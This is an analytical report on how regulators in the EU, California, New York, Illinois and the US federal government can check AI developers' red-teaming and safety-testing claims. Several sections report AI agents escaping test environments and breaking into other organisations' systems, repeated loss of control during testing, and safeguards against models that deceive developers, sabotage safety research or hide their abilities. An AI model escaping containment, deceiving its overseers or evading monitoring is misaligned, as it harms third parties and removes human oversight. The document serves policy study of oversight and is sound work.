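The AI Office learns from documents what a developer says it did. It can check whether a reported result was accurate by repeating the test. It can also repeat the test with more effort, for instance by giving the model better tools or more computing time. If the model's score on a hacking task then rises from 20% to 60%, the developer's elicitation was poor, even if the developer described its method carefully.

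The Commission can learn even more by trying new attacks. Suppose a developer reports that all of its 1,000 attempts to get help with a cyberattack failed. The Commission's testers then make 200 attempts and succeed six times, a rate of 3%. If each of the developer's attempts had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability of 1,000 failures would be 0.97^1000, or about 6 × 10^-14, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Either the developer's attacks were weaker, the model or its safeguards had changed, or the report was wrong. The AI Office could then ask for the original transcripts and look for evidence of each explanation.

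But a second test can't show how long the first team worked or why it stopped. The AI Office needs logs, contracts and staff records for that. It also has to allow for hindsight, since its testers may use a technique that nobody knew about when the developer released the model. If the Commission's testers find nothing, the value of that result depends on how hard they tried, as it does when the developer's testers find nothing.

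### Independent experts and the provider's rights

The Commission can recruit experts through a public call, keep a standing list of those who qualify, or hire them under the EU's procurement rules. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

To assess an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has previously carried out evaluations for it. Each expert signs a declaration of interests and must maintain adequate information security.

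These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify anyone. This flexibility is probably necessary, because people who know how to test the most capable models often learned how by working for the companies that make them. The look-back period is still an improvement on the code, and here the developer doesn't choose its own evaluator.

A provider may object to an expert, though the Commission need not act on the objection. If the case moves towards a fine, the provider gets several further protections:

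- The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes.
- The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the full file, but may not pass it on to the company.
- The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request or other investigative step restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time that the case spends before the EU's Court of Justice.

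This could take a long time, and the developer may replace the model within months. The regulation therefore allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and it must find at first sight that the provider has infringed the rules. It can't impose these measures on a dangerous model unless it can identify a rule that the provider appears to have broken.

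### The first requests

The requests of 24 August included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked how much access companies give external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Those last two questions are relevant to token testing, because a company can hire a respected evaluator, give it access only through a text box, and ignore its findings.

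In an interview reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. She said the Commission had not written to every provider, because it had been talking closely with some of them for months. In all, the Commission had contacted more than 30 AI companies, many of them about copyright.

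OpenAI and Anthropic were a special case because their agents had escaped from test environments that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The press coverage does not make clear whether the questions about the incidents were part of the August requests or came separately in October.

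*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These later questions suggest that the Commission thought this information was missing. A company that volunteers information can choose which incidents to describe, but it may be fined if it answers a formal request incompletely.

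In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings is the formal step towards a possible fine, but the Commission can demand information or test a model without doing so.

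### Whether the Act covers internal testing

The incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts much of the work done before release. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2 separately excludes research, testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. That exception probably doesn't settle whether the Act covers the incidents, because in the Act such testing means planned trials outside the laboratory, and the companies meant to keep these tests inside it.

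In September, legal experts were already questioning how far the Commission's powers extended, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) set out the two main positions. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays them, Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

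An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

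Scannell has the stronger argument about the escape itself. Under the Act, a company places a model on the market by supplying it in the course of business, and a break-in is not a supply. The exemption's wording offers little support for the official's test of effects on the market, though it would be a sensible test for a legislator to adopt. The virus comparison explains why such a rule would be useful, but it doesn't show that the rule exists.

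But the Commission has other arguments. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would work best against a company already selling the same model, or a closely related one, in Europe. The Commission also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, so a developer that already relies on its new model in-house may have lost the exemption before the test began.

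The dispute matters less for models that reach customers. Their providers must show that they have done adversarial testing, and under recital 114 much of that testing should happen before release. If the exemption also protected the records of those tests, the AI Office would have little left to check. The more natural reading is that a developer may test as it likes before release, but has to account for that testing once it sells the model.

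A bigger problem is that the Commission may not be able to test a model before its release. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that it can. Scannell reads the Act as ruling this out, because an unreleased model does not yet meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. If Scannell is right, the Commission could test a model only once the public was already using it. It would have no power to test a model that a company used only for research and never released, however capable the model was.

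### Whether the AI Office has enough people

In a parliamentary reply before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that over 40 were in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. The two unit figures may reflect different dates or ways of counting. Both are far below the 100 safety staff that the chairs of the code's drafting process called for.

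The safety unit could do little testing by itself, as a rough calculation shows. CSIS counted about eighteen models above the European threshold in May 2026, and the code names four risks that every signatory must assess. Suppose five people spend 20 working days, the code's example of an appropriate testing period, on each risk for each model. That comes to 7,200 working days, or about 33 people for a year, which is most of the unit. Few people would be left to read Model Reports, answer companies' questions or test the next year's models.

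Outside help will close part of the gap. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, so they presumably have limited time for weeks of testing. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support evaluations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency assists the Commission department that the office belongs to. Contractors could add many more hours if the Commission pays for them.

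Critics within the EU have attacked the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In an open letter described in Uuk's November newsletter, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the amount of computation used.

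The AI Office doesn't need to test every model to influence developers. Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, but the possibility of an audit affects how people fill in the rest. A few unannounced evaluations a year might have a similar effect on AI developers. However, Article 92 does not clearly provide for random checks, so the Commission would have to find a provider's information insufficient or present each check as an investigation of systemic risk.

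## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The full text, available in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not contain the terms "red teaming" or "adversarial testing". A developer has to attack its own model only if its plan commits it to doing so.

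California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It was the first state bill on potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI to become law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the Illinois law also requires an annual audit.

### How a duty to test can arise under SB 53

1. A large developer publishes a frontier AI framework. It must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and how it reviews those assessments before release.
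2. The developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework. Any testing it has promised there becomes a legal duty.
3. When it releases a new model, or a substantially modified one, it publishes a transparency report. This summarises the risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part.
4. The state's Attorney General can sue if the developer breaks its framework, fails to publish a required document, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance.

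Suppose a developer promises in its framework that an outside team will attack every new model for four weeks before release. If the team gets only three weeks, the developer has broken SB 53. Suppose a second developer promises "appropriate testing, as determined by our safety staff". If it hires six contractors for two days, as in the earlier example of a token exercise, and its safety staff call that appropriate, it has probably complied.

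The word "approaches" in SB 53 gives developers a lot of discretion. A developer could write that it relies on its own staff to assess catastrophic risks, and then report that no third-party evaluators were involved. SB 53 does not forbid this, though it might embarrass the company.

The ban on misleading statements is the statute's strongest provision against token testing. The second developer can truthfully report that its contractors "found no serious flaws". But if it describes their two days of work as "extensive red teaming", the Attorney General could call that materially misleading, whatever the framework promised. The developer would then have to argue, as a defence under SB 53, that the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A company therefore takes less legal risk by saying little about its testing than by praising it.

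### Which developers and which risks

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later training by the developer, so a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training and another 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning crosses the threshold. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set this figure at $100 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

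Smaller developers of frontier models don't have to write a framework. They must still publish a basic transparency report, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's penalty section applies only to large developers, so the law provides no fine for a smaller company that violates either requirement.

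From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. At present, outsiders often can't verify this.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law further. It requires a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

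- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A model that helps a criminal hack a chain of hospitals, with the criminal supervising every step, appears to fall outside this list. The European Code of Practice requires signatories to also assess the risks of large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so a developer could write a framework that satisfies California's law but omits much of what it must test in Europe.

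### What California receives

SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators removed an earlier requirement to disclose these assessments publicly.

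The office can learn from a summary that an assessment took place and what the developer concluded, but not how much effort went into it. SB 53 doesn't let the office demand the underlying transcripts, inspect a model or run its own tests, all of which the European Commission can now do.

Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This is the only record-keeping duty in the chapter on frameworks and reports. It covers only material that was originally in a document, so it does not require a company to have its contractors keep notes.

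The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The maximum was cut from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion, compared with a European maximum of 3%. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so the Attorney General could argue that a company that repeats a misleading claim in five transparency reports has committed five violations.

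### Who would notice a broken promise

California's approach is known as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the governor. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence. The law also "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims".

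The first half of that description fits the statute better than the second. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". The group argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The bill once required independent audits from 2030, according to the legislature's analysis, but late amendments removed them. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

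Whistleblowers are probably the most useful of those three sources, because somebody on the red team usually knows whether the exercise was serious. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law to the Attorney General. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

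These protections have two gaps when it comes to adversarial testing. First, according to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protections, which leaves out many hired red teamers. Second, an employee who thinks the testing was far too thin has no breach to report if the company's framework promised nothing better. The employee would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and weak testing alone may not establish that.

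### The argument over self-written frameworks

One objection to this design is that it rewards vagueness, because the Attorney General can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one, whose meaning a company's lawyers can dispute. If developers understand this, their frameworks should become less informative over time.

Defenders can reply that SB 53 improves on the previous situation, in which developers could drop a published commitment at any time. Now a broken commitment can lead to a penalty, and a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a developer replaces "four weeks of external testing" with "appropriate testing", outsiders can compare the two versions and question the change.

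The reply is right about existing commitments but less convincing about new ones, since a company that has never promised four weeks has nothing to justify. The 30-day rule is also weaker than it looks, because a company could change its plan on 1 March, release a model on 5 March and publish the change on 30 March. The transparency report due on 5 March should reveal the change, but only if it describes the testing in enough detail.

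SB 53 has two requirements that a court could use to limit how vague a framework may be. First, a framework must "describe" the developer's approach to each subject, and a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" is liable. The Attorney General could argue that a reference to "appropriate testing" does not describe an approach. Second, a framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices, so a developer would find it harder to omit red teaming once an accepted standard for it exists. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. That choice will probably affect testing more than the size of the fines will.

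In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive had described the model as the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the framework. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

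OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in testing. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

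The disagreement over wording rested on a disagreement over testing. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project doubted that these could rule out the ability, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even though the framework's trigger was fairly specific, it was still up to OpenAI to interpret it, choose the test and judge the result.

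SB 53's good-faith defence covers statements, such as a claim to have complied, but not a failure to follow the framework. A court could still treat an honest misreading by OpenAI as less severe when setting the penalty. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because a company can satisfy SB 53 with almost any plan it follows and describes honestly.

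### New York's lost test records

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started with more demanding testing requirements. The New York State Senate text of the 2025 bill required each large developer to have a safety protocol that would "describe in detail the testing procedure" for unreasonable risks of critical harm. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, adds that developers had to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

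That duty would have made token exercises much easier to expose. If the six contractors had recorded their 300 attempts along with the model version and settings, an expert could have read the attempts in an afternoon and seen how weak they were. The expert could also have repeated and varied them to find out whether a slightly better attack worked. Five random samples, the minimum in a European Model Report, would reveal much less.

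New York's final law almost certainly omits the duty to keep replicable test records. The governor signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and, after negotiating with lawmakers, signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the entire 2025 article. The new article follows California's law so closely that it repeats SB 53's statement of intent about developers "taking due care" almost word for word. SB 53 does not require developers to keep replicable test records, and none of the new article's ten section headings concerns such a requirement.

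New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds mostly administrative requirements to the Californian model. Large developers must file a disclosure with the state and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York's new article also includes a section on rulemaking authority. If that authority extends to the content of frameworks or reports, the state could use it to ask for some of the testing detail that the amendment removed. In California, by contrast, legislators deleted the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and left the Department of Technology to make recommendations.

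### The Illinois audit

Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 7 July 2026. According to *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the act's annual audit requirement has no counterpart in California or New York. Otherwise, the act copies most of SB 53, including both thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk.

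| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

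Section 10(d) requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. A company that does not have the audit done faces the penalties in the table.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that has hired such experts could therefore qualify without specializing in AI. Experts are surely meant to take part in the audit itself, but the section refers only to the firm's experience of working with them.

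The independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having any financial interest in each other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The developer also chooses the auditor, and section 10(d) does not require it to change auditors periodically. A small firm could earn most of its income from one developer and hope to be hired again the next year. The European code at least addresses this problem by banning financial dependence.

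The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This is broader access than California's Office of Emergency Services gets. But the developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and removal. Those precautions make sense for details of a biological weapons test, but they could make a serious check of a log of 10,000 attempted jailbreaks very slow, because an auditor would want to sort and sample the log by computer.

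The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. It must also list the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, explain the method and the information reviewed, and be signed by the lead auditor.

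Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years, but the state may never see it, because the Act gives officials who ask for access the report "with redactions". Another section exempts any unredacted version "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, although the Act doesn't give them a clear right to it.

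### Why the audit does not test safety

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the audit as a new requirement of independent verification. The auditor verifies compliance with section 10, which requires a developer to write a framework, follow it, publish reports and avoid misleading statements. Section 10 does not require a model to be safe or a test to be good.

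An auditor of the first imaginary developer asks for its contract with the outside team and the team's logs, finds that testing lasted three weeks instead of the promised four, and may report a material deviation. An auditor of the second finds a memo in which the safety staff judged two days of testing to be appropriate, and reports substantial compliance. Both audits are accurate, yet the developer whose model received far more testing gets the worse report.

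Section 10 audits could address the quality of testing in one way, because they cover the section's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer states after a two-day test that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, a determined auditor could ask whether the test made that statement reasonable. Illinois also requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". But the Act gives the auditor access to materials and does not mention access to the model, so it is unclear whether an auditor could insist on running an attack. Most auditors will probably prefer the narrower reading, which is easier to carry out and less likely to annoy the client.

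The legislature had a reasonable case for limiting the audit in this way. An auditor can check from records whether a test lasted four weeks, but there is no agreed measure of whether four weeks was enough. If the auditor certified a model as safe, the public would be relying on a judgement that the auditor could not support. A compliance audit also fills the gap that Americans for Responsible Innovation identified in California, because someone checks for broken promises every year without waiting for a leak.

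But the audit also gives companies more reason to promise little. Under SB 53, a company that makes a precise promise runs some risk that the Attorney General will learn of a breach, and under SB 315 it pays an auditor to look for one. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from July 2026, licensed reviewers would "assess the adequacy" of a very large developer's framework. That is harder than checking whether the developer kept its promises, and the Illinois Act doesn't assign the task to anyone. It does allow a developer to comply through an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, if that also requires independent audits.

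### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July break-in at Hugging Face and the testing that led to it. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the state's unfair competition law and a civil code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

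The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper supervision. According to the Attorney General, OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control, missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) says the case concerns deceptive safety claims and danger to the public. The Attorney General makes the allegations "based on information and belief", and they have not been proved.

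The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies" and of making misleading statements about safety. These accusations correspond to the two main breaches that SB 53 punishes. A violation of SB 53 could also support a claim under the unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices in general.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines of at most $1 million each, whereas a court that finds a public nuisance can order the company to end it, which could require the company to change how it runs its tests. Under the older laws, the Attorney General also doesn't have to show that the promise OpenAI broke was in its published framework rather than in an internal policy or a blog post.

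SB 53 is a poor fit for this kind of incident in any case. It requires developers to report a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other categories cover theft of model weights that results in injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Depending on the facts, SB 53 may not have required it to report any of those cases. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some of the incident categories to events that "actually result in harm".

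The complaint also illustrates how much verification depends on a company's cooperation. Bonta's office used subpoenas, a stronger power than any SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services. The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages describing selected incidents in general terms. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If an Attorney General with subpoenas can't get a full list of incidents, an outsider reading a transparency report has little chance of learning how the company tests.

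One part of the complaint could hinder good testing. The state criticises OpenAI because the company "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while experimenting with its models. Thorough testers often need to do this, and the European code provides for it. The complaint is better read as an argument that a developer that removes the safeguards inside a model needs stronger barriers around it. CyberScoop notes that evaluation organisations such as METR have testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions in the prompt to restrain them. If the court accepts the state's case, developers could respond by building better test environments or by running fewer tests on unrestrained models. SB 53 would not stop a developer from running fewer of these tests unless it had promised them in its own framework.

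## US federal policy, and red teaming as a legal defence in Texas and Colorado

No federal law requires American AI developers to red-team their own models. Executive Order 14110 came closest by requiring some developers to report the results of their red teaming. It lasted less than fifteen months, and the federal arrangements that followed are voluntary. Texas and Colorado instead offered legal protection to companies that find their own violations through red teaming.

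### The reporting rule of 2023

President Biden based the order's reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The biological threshold was lower presumably because a specialised model can help design a pathogen without being large. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second.

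Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued guidance, the order required these developers to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on subjects such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. A company that had done no testing had nothing to report. If it had hired six contractors for two days, it would have had to report that exercise, but the order set no standard by which officials could reject it as inadequate. The IAPP described the order as stronger than its wording, saying it required developers to red team their models to forthcoming federal standards and submit the results.

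In January 2024 the White House announced that it had started using the Defense Production Act to compel reports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey, then proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it planned to cross the threshold for models or clusters within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including some about red teaming, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

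The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster. The government did not publish what companies sent it, so outsiders can't tell how much testing the companies reported or whether any official questioned it.

### Testing by agreement

The federal government now relies on developers' consent to test their models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does the testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a "sharp change" for an administration that had prioritised rapid innovation. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, according to CSIS.

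CAISI's testing before release is an advantage over the European system, since the European Commission may have no power to test a model until it is on the market. But Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that CAISI has no regulatory authority. If CAISI finds a serious flaw a week before a launch, it can warn the developer and other officials but can't delay the launch.

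The House Science Committee has voted 29–0 for a separate bill that would authorise the center by statute. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin said the center's funding should perhaps be higher than even the proposed amendments allowed. The bill would make the center's position more secure, but it would not solve the problem of developers declining to cooperate.

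In June 2026 the president signed an order inviting companies to give the government early access to new models. CSIS attributes the renewed interest to Anthropic's Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House had considered requiring reviews, but the final order made them voluntary. It also cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example for most risks. This could be enough for a serious test if the testers are ready on the first day and can do more than type prompts.

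Outsiders can't check whether they do. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release it. The government has good reason to hide its test questions, because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't explain why it should also hide which risks it tests for or what access its testers get.

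Although participation is voluntary, companies may also feel pressure to share their models early because they have to consider what else the government could do. According to CSIS, on 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable.

### The White House Accord

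On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

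The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
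- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

None of these items mentions red teaming. A company could meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with a firm, and Stan notes that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before their control standards are due. An auditor might help improve those standards, but a company could also choose an auditor first and then write standards it knows it can pass. The published commitments don't specify what the auditor must examine, what access it gets or who reads its report.

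Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". A company that misses a deadline therefore faces embarrassment and a displeased White House. It could face legal trouble if it misleads the public, since consumer protection law covers false statements even when the underlying promise was voluntary. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on such a law. An attorney general would have a straightforward case against a company that announced an auditor it had never hired, but a much harder one against a company that hired a weak auditor, because no published standard of competence applies.

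### Who would audit under the FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a stronger measure, a bill on independent audits that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would divide developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier would also have to meet the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

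| Tier | Who is in it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | None |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Annual audit of compliance with the company's own framework |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Continuing assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

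The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, with two differences that matter for red teaming. First, the federal auditor would get access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials, so it could interview the people who attacked the model and might be able to attack it too. Second, the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks. A company that promised only "appropriate testing" might fail to meet them, whereas under California's law it could argue that it had kept its promise. The bill itself doesn't require red teaming, but the department could use these requirements to do so.

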